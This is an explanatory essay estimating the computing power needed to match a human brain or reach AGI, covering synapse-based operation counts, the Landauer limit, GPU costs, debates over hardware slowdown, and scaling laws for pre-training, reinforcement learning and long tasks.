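A copied brain, or any other general intelligence, would need a computer fast enough to run it. Nobody knows how fast that computer must be. The brain does not work in countable arithmetic steps, so researchers have to estimate how much arithmetic would reproduce what it does, and their estimates depend on how much of the biology they think matters.

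### Counting the brain's operations

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of converting the brain's processing into floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips do.

The method Carlsmith trusts most counts events at synapses, the junctions between neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical spike to its synapses, and each spike raises or lowers the voltage of the neuron on the other side by an amount called the synapse's weight. In the simplest model, that is one addition. The total number of operations per second is then

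$$\underbrace{10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}}_{\text{synapses}} \times \underbrace{0.1\text{ to }1}_{\text{spikes per second}} \times \underbrace{1\text{ to }100}_{\text{operations per spike}} = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}.$$

The allowance of 100 operations per spike is large enough to cover complications. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, allotted 40 operations to the way a spike's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds. Many earlier estimates assumed around 100 spikes a second, but Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of only 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

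A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Simple models take about 10,000 operations a second per neuron and the more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model takes about a million, so $10^{11}$ neurons would need $10^{15}$ or $10^{17}$ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks the computation needed for learning falls within the same range. Slower chemical signals probably add little, because neurons release them less often and many of them act on whole groups of cells.

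Other methods give similar numbers. Moravec estimated that replacing the retina would take $10^9$ calculations a second and scaled this up to $10^{14}$ for the whole brain, though the retina may not be typical of the brain. AI Impacts compared how fast brains and computers move information, and got $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$. Carlsmith concludes that $10^{15}$ is more likely than not to be enough to match a brain, and gives an under 10% chance that it takes more than $10^{21}$. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find a number that is enough, though a better design might need fewer.

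People have criticised the range from both sides. Some think the factor of 100 is mostly padding, since it rests largely on Sarpeshkar's figure plus a safety margin. Without that factor, the range would stop at $10^{15}$. Current AI gives this view some support. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters per word and writes 50 words a second does about $10^{13}$ operations a second, which is the bottom of the range, although it lacks many human abilities.

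In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues reported that an artificial network needed seven layers to reproduce a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. Carlsmith estimates that such models need $10^7$ to $10^{10}$ operations a second per cell, which would mean $10^{18}$ to $10^{21}$ for a brain. But a deep network may use more computation than is needed to describe a neuron, and nobody has shown that thinking depends on reproducing every spike exactly. Beniaguev's team also found that a much smaller network was enough once they removed one type of receptor from the simulated cell.

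### Noise and digital precision

Voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain vary continuously, whereas a digital chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits. People who think this difference doesn't matter usually argue that neurons are noisy. If random fluctuations keep shifting a voltage by some amount, much smaller differences can't reliably affect what the brain does. The neuroscientist Christof Koch doubted that the useful range of such a variable exceeds about 100 times its noise. A range that wide allows about 100 distinguishable levels, or $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the strength of a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits, and other estimates go down to one bit or less. Digital chips ordinarily do arithmetic with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers.

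Hava Siegelmann showed in 1995 that an idealised neural network could compute things no Turing machine can if its weights were real numbers with infinitely many digits. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that realistic noise removes this advantage and leaves the network no more powerful than a machine with finitely many states.

The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel argued in 2015 that no Turing machine can simulate the brain, because its processes are analog. Others have narrower doubts. Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that the brain might manipulate the randomness of its synapses in computationally complex ways, and Eric Jonas was not convinced by any argument for a limit on how much information a neuron can store. If these narrower doubts are justified, a computer would need more bits and operations, but still a finite number.

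Simulated networks of neurons can be extremely sensitive to small changes. When Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman altered one spike out of millions in their simulation, the whole pattern of firing changed within half a second. This is weak evidence that thinking depends on that level of detail, because real brains undergo disturbances like this all the time and keep working.

AI training provides more direct evidence about precision. In June 2026 NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips, published guides to training large language models with 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, though groups of these numbers share a scaling factor. So a network can learn language with less precision per number than Koch allowed for a neuron.

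### The Landauer limit

Physics gives an upper bound that does not depend on how neurons work. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends only on the temperature $T$:

$$E = k_B T \ln 2 = (1.38 \times 10^{-23}) \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules},$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and 300 kelvin is about room temperature. A brain on 20 watts can therefore erase at most

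$$\frac{20}{2.9 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}\ \text{bits per second}.$$

Anders Sandberg's often-quoted figure of $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ is higher because he assumes $1.3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per erasure, less than half the standard value.

The bound applies to erasures, so a reversible operation, which erases nothing, has no minimum energy. A brain could in principle do a lot of reversible computing, although there is no good evidence that brains do. Converting erasures to arithmetic operations also requires an extra assumption, since one multiplication on a chip involves many bits. Carlsmith thinks matching a brain is unlikely to take more operations than the bound suggests, but does not consider the argument conclusive.

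Real brains are probably far from the limit. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use $10^5$ to $10^8$ times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Dividing the bound by these factors leaves roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ erasures a second, close to the range from counting synapses. This agreement is encouraging, but the two methods count different things. The limit also doesn't show how close engineers can get to it with digital chips. In 2026, chips use about 100 million times as much energy for one 8-bit operation as the minimum needed to erase a bit. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because each operation involves many bits and a reliable switch needs far more than the minimum energy.

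### The brain and current chips

In 2020, Carlsmith compared the brain with Nvidia's V100, a graphics processor (GPU) that did about $10^{14}$ operations a second and cost around $10,000. Each of the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 rack, which developers were using to train leading models in 2026, can do about $5 \times 10^{15}$ at 8 bits, the precision that Carlsmith guessed would be adequate. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts according to *The Reticle Limit*, a blog post on chip manufacturing, so each GPU accounts for about 1.7 kilowatts. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, gives an estimate that Microsoft pays about $100 per megawatt-hour for electricity. With these figures and perfect use of the chips, running one brain's worth of computation would take:

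| Operations per second | Whose estimate | GPUs | Power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | Carlsmith's low end | 0.002 | 3 watts | under a tenth of a cent |
| $10^{15}$ | Carlsmith's best guess | 0.2 | 330 watts | 3 cents |
| $10^{17}$ | Carlsmith's high end | 20 | 33 kilowatts | $3.30 |
| $10^{21}$ | Dettmers in 2015 | 200,000 | 330 megawatts | $33,000 |
| $10^{25}$ | High end of an informal poll at a brain emulation workshop | 2 billion | 3,300 gigawatts | $330 million |

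On Carlsmith's best guess, one GPU performs as much computation as five brains, but a brain gets about 17 times as much computation from each watt. Only the machine in the last row is physically out of reach, since it would take nearly all the electricity the world generates. At the $10^{21}$ estimate, human-level AI would be possible but useless for most purposes, because the electricity alone would cost far more than any employee. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* similarly argues that if each robot needed 10,000 high-end GPUs to control it, scenarios in which AI runs large numbers of robots would be implausible.

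The hardware also needs enough memory. Storing one byte for each of $10^{14}$ synapses takes 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of more than 500 of these GPUs, even though a fifth of one could do the arithmetic. Izhikevich lacked the memory to store the synapses in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every step. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, the neuroscientist points out that a brain keeps long-term memory and computation in the same place, whereas a conventional computer may need many extra operations to find and update what it has stored.

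This is a serious difficulty for copying a brain, but it matters less for AGI in general, because another program might not need a number for every synapse. In the discussion under *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, a reader made much the same objection to an earlier analysis by Dettmers, suggesting that it would be more reasonable as an argument about whole brain emulation.

### An argument from the cost of energy

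Hippke, in *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, an undated forum post, used energy requirements to argue against runaway improvement. Hippke assumed that the Landauer limit holds and reversible computing is impractical, that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power used to produce it, and that better algorithms eventually run out. Doing the same work in half the time takes more than twice the energy, and many copies of a system cannot divide most tasks perfectly. An AGI running on one kilowatt might therefore need ten times the power for a few more points of intelligence, and progress would stall.

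One reader objected that the post's energy price, which the reader took to be one euro per $10^{22}$ operations, came from assumptions about existing technology and was not a physical limit. The reader had a point, because erasing $10^{22}$ bits at the Landauer limit takes only 29 joules, which costs less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. On a GB200 rack, the electricity for $10^{22}$ operations costs roughly a hundred times the price the reader cited.

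Another reader argued that a computer could be 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a brain and still cost less per hour to run than the minimum wage in many countries. This is too optimistic if electricity costs $100 per megawatt-hour, because the computer would use 200 kilowatts and cost $20 an hour. If it were 3,000 times less efficient, it would cost $6 an hour.

A third reply noted that a person's brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours of energy, or $350 worth, by the age of 20. Some very intelligent people are that young, so no law of physics requires more energy for high intelligence. Hippke objected that evolution had first spent energy producing the genome. The reader answered that this energy went into discovering the design and does not affect the minimum needed to run or train it. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion also doesn't have to go on forever to matter. One reader argued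 that even if improvement stopped after ten doublings beyond human level, the result would be far more intelligent than people. Hippke's best remaining point is that nobody knows whether minds much more intelligent than people are possible, but that doesn't prevent machines from matching people.

### Dettmers's case that chips have stopped improving

Dettmers, an expert on running neural networks at low precision, made a more detailed hardware argument in December 2025. He begins with the energy needed to move data. A processor can only work on numbers that have reached it, and the energy needed to move them rises steeply with distance. According to figures that John Hennessy of Stanford University showed in January 2026, in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, fetching data from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 units of energy, compared with 1.1 for a 16-bit multiplication.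 As transistors shrink, the energy needed for arithmetic falls much faster than the energy needed to move data.

Dettmers argued that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that manufacturers have since relied on features they can add only once, such as faster memory, special circuits for multiplying matrices, and number formats of 16, then 8, then 4 bits. Going below 4 bits brings trade-offs rather than clear gains. He expected improvements in connecting chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also considered the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, close to physically optimal. Steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, and better GPUs used to offset much of that growth. He concluded that without further GPU improvements, scaling had one or perhaps two years left.

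We can check the claim about 2018 by comparing the V100, released in 2017, with a GPU from the GB200 rack, available about seven years later. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that chips of the newer GPU's generation would cost $30,000 to $40,000, and the table uses the midpoint, $35,000.

| | V100 | GB200 GPU | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ | 20 times |
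| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 0.9 | 8 | 9 times |
| Operations per dollar of purchase price | 12.5 billion | 71 billion | 5.7 times |
| Bandwidth per dollar of purchase price | 90 megabytes | 230 megabytes | 2.5 times |

So performance per dollar kept growing after 2018, even at the same precision and with matrix circuits in both chips. But it grew by only about 28% a year, while the compute used for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. Most of the growth in compute came from buying more chips. The performance figures are also peak values, and Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, warn that comparisons between recent generations are not as simple as Nvidia suggests.

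Dettmers's argument about memory is stronger, because bandwidth improved about half as much as arithmetic did. The GB200 GPU can do about 310 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, up from about 140 for the V100. A 16-bit parameter is two bytes, and a language model uses it for two operations per word, one multiplication and one addition. The GPU therefore has to process about 310 words at once to use its full arithmetic speed. Training does this easily, but a company answering users' questions can do it only by grouping many users' requests together, which is one reason Dettmers thinks large models need a large user base to run cheaply.

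Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, announced for the second half of 2026, continues this pattern. Nvidia says it trains 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor at 4-bit precision, with 2.8 times the memory bandwidth and 1.6 times as many transistors. These gains are hard to reconcile with the claim that GPUs no longer improve meaningfully, although much of the increase comes from specialising further in low-precision arithmetic, as Dettmers would expect.

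A slowdown in chip improvement is not enough to support his conclusion that AGI will never happen. The conclusion also depends on his definition, which requires AGI to do physical work. He argues that robots would learn too slowly because data from the physical world is so expensive, but this has no bearing on cognitive tasks. He also holds that people have reached the physical limit of intelligence because a pregnant woman could not eat enough to feed two larger brains, but a data centre does not have that limit. His claim about the transformer would be more relevant, but he gives no proof of it. He still considers AI useful, and in the debate with Fu that FirstMark published, he urged people to use AI agents or be left behind.

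### Fu's reply

Fu replied within days, and Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his reply. The most advanced training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and systems answering users often use less than 10%. Better software and 4-bit training could put some of the unused capacity to work. Fu also argues that current models are a poor guide to what current hardware can do, because developers trained them on older chips.

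The record supports him on the delay. According to Lockwood, Microsoft first had a GB200 rack running in October 2024, but OpenAI released its first model trained partly on such racks only in December 2025, and its first trained entirely on them in February 2026. The 2025 progress that Dettmers judged unimpressive therefore came mostly from the previous generation of hardware.

Better utilisation can multiply useful computation by five at most, though, by going from 20% to 100%. Training compute that grows fourfold a year would use up that gain in 14 months. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic doubles peak speed, which would cover another six months of growth. These are one-off gains of the kind Dettmers describes. Fu's argument therefore shows that Dettmers set his deadline too early, but not that hardware can keep improving indefinitely.

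By December 2026 there was no sign that progress had stalled. Models had improved quickly all year, and developers were still expanding their data centres. Dettmers's longer deadline, the end of 2027, had not yet passed.

### How long computing power can keep growing

Since chips improve by much less than fourfold a year, growth in compute depends mostly on how many of them developers can buy, power and connect. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, the study that Google DeepMind relies on for its claim about inputs, found electricity to be the tightest constraint. Chip supply came next because it depends on advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and on the memory itself. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of the packaging, and three companies make nearly all the memory. Two of them, SK Hynix and Micron, had sold their entire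 2026 supply by the end of 2025.

The price of electricity is a smaller problem than getting enough of it in one place. Lockwood estimates that powering a gigawatt of GPUs costs about $850 million a year. Huang has estimated that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build. NVIDIA says power can account for 40% of operating expenses, but operating expenses exclude the purchase of the chips.

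The forum essay *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* and its discussion include estimates that Anthropic would have about 3 gigawatts of computing power at the end of 2026 and OpenAI more than 4, and that both could reach 10 by the end of 2027. The same discussion puts the general trend at about threefold growth a year. If Anthropic kept to that trend until the end of 2030, it would need over 240 gigawatts, about half the average electricity output of the United States. Growth will almost certainly have to slow before then.

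Money may run short sooner. Lockwood cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing time falls by 70% to 80% in two years, or roughly half each year. Suppose a gigawatt of GPUs earns $30 billion in its first year, the lower of two figures Lockwood considers. It would then earn $15 billion in the second year and $7.5 billion in the third, and its total revenue would never exceed $60 billion. That would barely cover construction, leaving little for electricity or research. Investors would have to expect much higher revenue per gigawatt, which they would get if AI became considerably more useful.

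*Slowdown after 2028*, another forum essay, predicts that growth in compute will slow once developers can no longer increase their budgets. Compute would then grow only as fast as the amount of computation chips deliver per dollar. Training data might run short too. One reader of the essay suspects that the largest collections of text already repeat the same content in different words, so twenty explanations of Schrödinger's equation may teach a model no more about it than ten used twice.

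A slowdown of this kind would affect when AGI arrives much more than whether it can exist. If, for example, AGI needed 1,000 times the compute of the largest training runs of 2026, growth of four times a year would supply it in five years. With flat budgets and chips improving by 28% a year, it would take 28 years. Better algorithms could shorten that to about five years if they kept tripling the value of each operation every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate they have been doing. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, so software progress would probably slow along with hardware.

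## Experiments on what more scale buys

Knowing how fast compute can grow is useful only if we also know how much ability each increase adds. Researchers measure this by training a series of models that differ in one design parameter, such as size, and plotting how well each one does. They find diminishing returns almost everywhere but disagree about how quickly returns diminish, and the best-known figure suggests a faster decline than later fits do.

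### Model size and training data

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then measured the loss on text the models had not seen. As long as nothing else was in short supply, the loss $L$ fell as a power of each input:

$$L \propto N^{-0.076}, \qquad L \propto D^{-0.095}, \qquad L \propto C^{-0.050}.$$

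Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $C$ the compute, divided optimally between the two. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and doubling the compute cuts it by about 3%. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude. Changing the shape of the network, even by a factor of 40 in the ratio of width to depth, had only a slight effect.

The same formulas imply that a developer with 100 times the compute should train a model 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much data. The formulas fitted their own data very well, but this advice turned out to be wrong for larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported a larger study, covering over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. It indicated that size and data should grow equally, by ten times each in this example.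 Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later tried to replicate the study in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Later researchers traced the error in the original formulas to the small size of the models, a failure to count some of their parameters, and an unsuitable warm-up period at the start of training.

Hoffmann's team fitted the loss with

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $E$ is the floor, the second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Training takes about $C = 6ND$ operations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split by substituting $C/6N$ for $D$ and minimising over $N$. The best $N$ grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, and the excess loss above the floor then falls as $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$.

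A refit by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, gives $E = 1.87$, $A = 521$, $B = 1{,}488$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.353$. For a budget of $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ operations, the best choice is then about 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and the predicted loss is

$$1.87 + 0.078 + 0.078 \approx 2.03.$$

With 100 times the compute, the predicted loss falls to 1.94. The total loss is only 4% lower, but the excess is 56% lower. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on unlimited data would have a slightly higher loss, 1.95, because the penalty for its limited size would remain.

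The choice between total and excess loss makes an enormous difference to how bad the returns look:

| Fit | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, total loss | 0.050 | 1,000,000 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, excess loss | 0.093 | 1,700 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, excess loss | 0.154 | 90 times |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, excess loss | 0.176 | 51 times |

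*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the second row and also reports the third. The millionfold figure that Forethought used comes from the first. If the floor is real, a better model can remove only the excess loss above it, and nobody can halve the total loss from here. The later fits are therefore more relevant, and considerably less discouraging. They are also less certain than they look, because nobody can observe the floor directly, and a higher guess for $E$ produces a larger exponent from the same data. The fits also used different text and divided it into tokens differently.

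These numbers don't measure what people can do with a model. In November 2024, The Obsolete Newsletter collected reports that gains from pre-training (training a model to predict text) had levelled off. According to some OpenAI employees, a forthcoming model called Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. They were criticizing the model's quality rather than its loss, and a model can have exactly the loss predicted for it and still disappoint its users.

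### Where the exponents come from

The usual theoretical explanation is that text contains a few patterns that matter a great deal and a very long tail of patterns that each matter a little. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, build on a family of models that make this precise. Rank the patterns by importance, and suppose that the $n$th adds $P/n^p$ to the loss until the network learns it. If a network with $N$ parameters can learn the first $N$ patterns, the loss from the rest is

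$$\sum_{n=N+1}^{\infty} \frac{P}{n^{p}} \approx \frac{P}{(p-1)\,N^{\,p-1}}.$$

This is a power law with exponent $p - 1$. An exponent of 0.35 means $p = 1.35$, so the thousandth pattern matters about one eleven-thousandth as much as the first. Doubling the network then removes about a fifth of the remaining loss, because many patterns are left and each contributes little to the loss.

The exponent for data is $(p-1)/q$, where $q$ measures how quickly the training signal weakens from one pattern to the next. Models learn patterns with a weak signal slowly, so extra data helps less when $q$ is larger. If $q = 1$, the exponents for size and data are equal, which is roughly what Hoffmann's team found.

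This theory describes a simplified learner, close to linear regression, and nobody has derived it for a real language model. But if it is even roughly right, the exponents depend heavily on the data, and a developer could improve them by choosing better data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Ben Sorscher and colleagues that error can fall exponentially, faster than any power law, if the developer knows which examples to discard. In practice the benefits have been smaller. Most of the historical web collections in one large comparison were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency.

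Simple laws also extrapolate poorly. Hoffmann's formula described the original runs well when Li and Maddison fitted it to all of them. But when they fitted it only to the lower-compute runs and left a fiftyfold gap in compute, its predictions for the higher-compute ones got worse, and wider gaps made them worse still. Their own formula, which also accounts for the number of examples the network processes at once, predicted losses well at up to 1,000 times the compute used to fit it, but the largest of those models had only 2 billion parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sensibly treats a scaling law as a local description whose slope can change from one range to another.

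### Reinforcement learning

Developers now follow pre-training with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing ways of doing this, mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

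$$\frac{R - R_0}{A - R_0} = \frac{C^{B}}{C^{B} + C_{\text{mid}}^{B}}.$$

The left side is the share of the total possible gain that the model has made after compute $C$. $R$ is its pass rate at that point, $R_0$ the pass rate at the start, $A$ the plateau, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ the steepness. The final recipe had a $B$ of about 2. At that steepness a model has made 80% of its gain by twice $C_{\text{mid}}$, 94% by four times and 99% by ten times. Gains level off much more sharply than under a power law, where each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining excess.

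The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely matched the next 50,000. But the plateau depended on the training recipe. In one comparison, doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer at 32-bit precision raised the estimated plateau from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches of problems slowed early progress but raised the final level. A larger model had a much higher plateau and overtook the small one with a sixth of its RL compute. Several popular techniques mainly changed how fast the model reached its plateau. So a run that flattens out may have reached the limit of its recipe at that model size without being near any limit on reinforcement learning.

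It is also hard to see a plateau coming. The slope of the S-curve against the logarithm of compute is

$$\frac{dR}{d\ln C} = \frac{B\,(R - R_0)(A - R)}{A - R_0},$$

which is near zero at both ends and largest halfway up. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, point out that an estimate made very early or very late in training will therefore tend to be low and unreliable. In the middle, the curve is close to a straight line, and a straight line has no plateau at all.

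In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-curve and a straight line to two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model. Over the first 200 steps, both shapes fitted almost equally well, so it was not yet possible to tell which run had more left to gain. When the researchers continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off.

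People also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes it more likely to use the ones it already has. Cheng and colleagues compared how many problems a model solves on the first try with how many it solves at least once in 1,024 tries. Most often, training raised the first number and lowered the second, so the model became more reliable on a narrower range of problems. On a planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, both rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first try and from 34% to 51% in 1,024 tries.

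Cheng's team also sorted the models' solutions by strategy. After training, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the solutions used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. This suggests that training produced new strategies, though 16 attempts are too few to show that the original model could never have found them. They also proved, for a simplified model, that reweighting old strategies can widen the range of solved problems without creating new strategies. If reinforcement learning mainly reweights old strategies, further gains will eventually require a better pre-trained model.

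Outside language, whether a scaling law appears can depend on the choice of measure. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score didn't extrapolate well. They then compared each pair of agents on the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and calculated Elo ratings as in chess. The ratings rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute of another should therefore win about four times in five, however strong both already are.

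The researchers used these scaling laws to plan a run with 100 times more compute, which set a record on Craftax. But over one range, the best model size in Craftax went down as compute increased. They link this to a known problem in which learning one part of a task interferes with learning another, and they doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

### Compute spent while answering

Reinforcement learning (RL) also taught models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so developers can now get better answers by letting a model reason for longer. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the gains from using more compute per answer with the gains from using more compute for RL training, based on charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. Giving a model 100 times more compute per answer typically raised its score on a hard test from about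 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through RL training would take 10,000 times more compute.

Ord checked this against later models. OpenAI's o3 was trained with about ten times as much RL compute as its predecessor o1, and matched o1's performance with about a third as many tokens per answer. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, though Ord could only infer how much more RL training it had received. His rule of thumb is that using ten times the RL compute improves performance about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer.

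Scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) brought gains for little extra compute while RL was a small part of training. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pre-training compute. Once RL uses as much as pre-training, the same step raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pre-training compute, a 5.5-fold increase. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025. Ord estimates that a gain comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about a million times more RL compute. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of its 200,000 GPUs with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs each, and using as much electricity as the world does in five years.

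The comparison of slopes is convincing for those models and tests. The millionfold estimate is much less certain, because it multiplies Ord's exchange rate by a second one, between compute for training and compute for answering, which rests partly on board-game experiments. Such rates vary widely. Noam Brown of OpenAI reportedly said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. The estimate also assumes that methods stay the same, but Khatri's team raised both the efficiency and the plateau by changing the recipe. In November 2025, Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning from cheap increases in RL. Models kept improving through 2026, but the leading developers rarely publish how much RL compute they use, so outsiders can't tell whether the slope has changed.

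Thinking for longer has a different drawback. It adds to the cost of every answer, so a developer can't spread that cost over more users, as it can with training. In one example Ord analysed, the reasoning model wrote about 30 times as much as the ordinary model it was probably built from, and most of the improvement came from the extra length. However, Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, an answer that costs 100 times too much today would be affordable in a little over three years.

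### Small gains in accuracy over long tasks

A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy seems to have gained almost nothing. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that on long tasks it has gained a great deal. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and that any mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing $H$ steps is $p^H$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $s$ gives

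$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At 99% accuracy per step, the task length that gives an even chance of success is $H = \ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99 \approx 69$ steps. At 99.9%, it is 693 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Each row has a tenth of the errors of the row above and about ten times the task length. The last column shows that people who need to rely on the work must accept much shorter tasks, because raising the success rate from 50% to 90% cuts the length by a factor of more than six.

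Returns still diminish in the strict sense. When errors are rare, the task length $H$ is close to $0.69$ divided by the error rate, so if the error rate falls as $x^{-a}$ for some input $x$, the length grows as $x^{a}$. With $a = 0.3$, ten times the input doubles the length, so each added unit of length takes more input than the last. But if the input grows tenfold a year, the length doubles every year, even while accuracy rises only from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75% and seems to have stalled. Whether the investment pays depends on what longer tasks are worth, and a task that takes a person a month may be worth much more than thirty tasks that each take a day.

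The formula assumes that errors are independent, that accuracy stays constant, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha's team used it only as an illustration, then tested real models. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, and asked it to keep a running total as they named one word after another. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, yet even for the best model, with 32 billion parameters, the chance of a perfect record fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99%, it would not have fallen that low until turn 69.

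Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted a chosen share of wrong answers into the history that the model could see. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made, even when its length stayed the same. One mistake therefore made later ones more likely. Larger models coped better with long histories but remained just as vulnerable to ones that contained errors. Models trained to reason before answering stayed accurate even when every previous answer in the history was wrong.

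In a second test, each model had to add up as many numbers as it could in one go with at least 80% reliability. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these results would correspond to accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8% per step. An ordinary test would barely detect such differences. These models are now old, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones.

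Addition is much simpler than running a project, where steps vary in difficulty and a bad plan can waste all of them. But people and AI agents can often notice a mistake and undo it. A model with 99% accuracy that caught and repaired nine out of ten of its errors would have an effective accuracy of 99.9% and last for about 693 steps rather than 69. The formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate how many steps a model will last. It still shows that a flattening score on short questions is poor evidence that models have stopped becoming more useful.

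### How much came from better algorithms

Better methods also let developers reach the same loss with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Genewein and colleagues attribute such gains largely to many small improvements that add up. Gundlach and colleagues looked for those improvements with ablation experiments, removing or replacing a component and measuring how much more compute the model then needed.

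In a small transformer, most individual changes gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains from all the changes tested multiply to 21.7, but making the changes together gave only 7.9, so the improvements partly overlapped. The total was still below 100, far short of 22,000, after including other people's estimates for better data, better tokens and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time.

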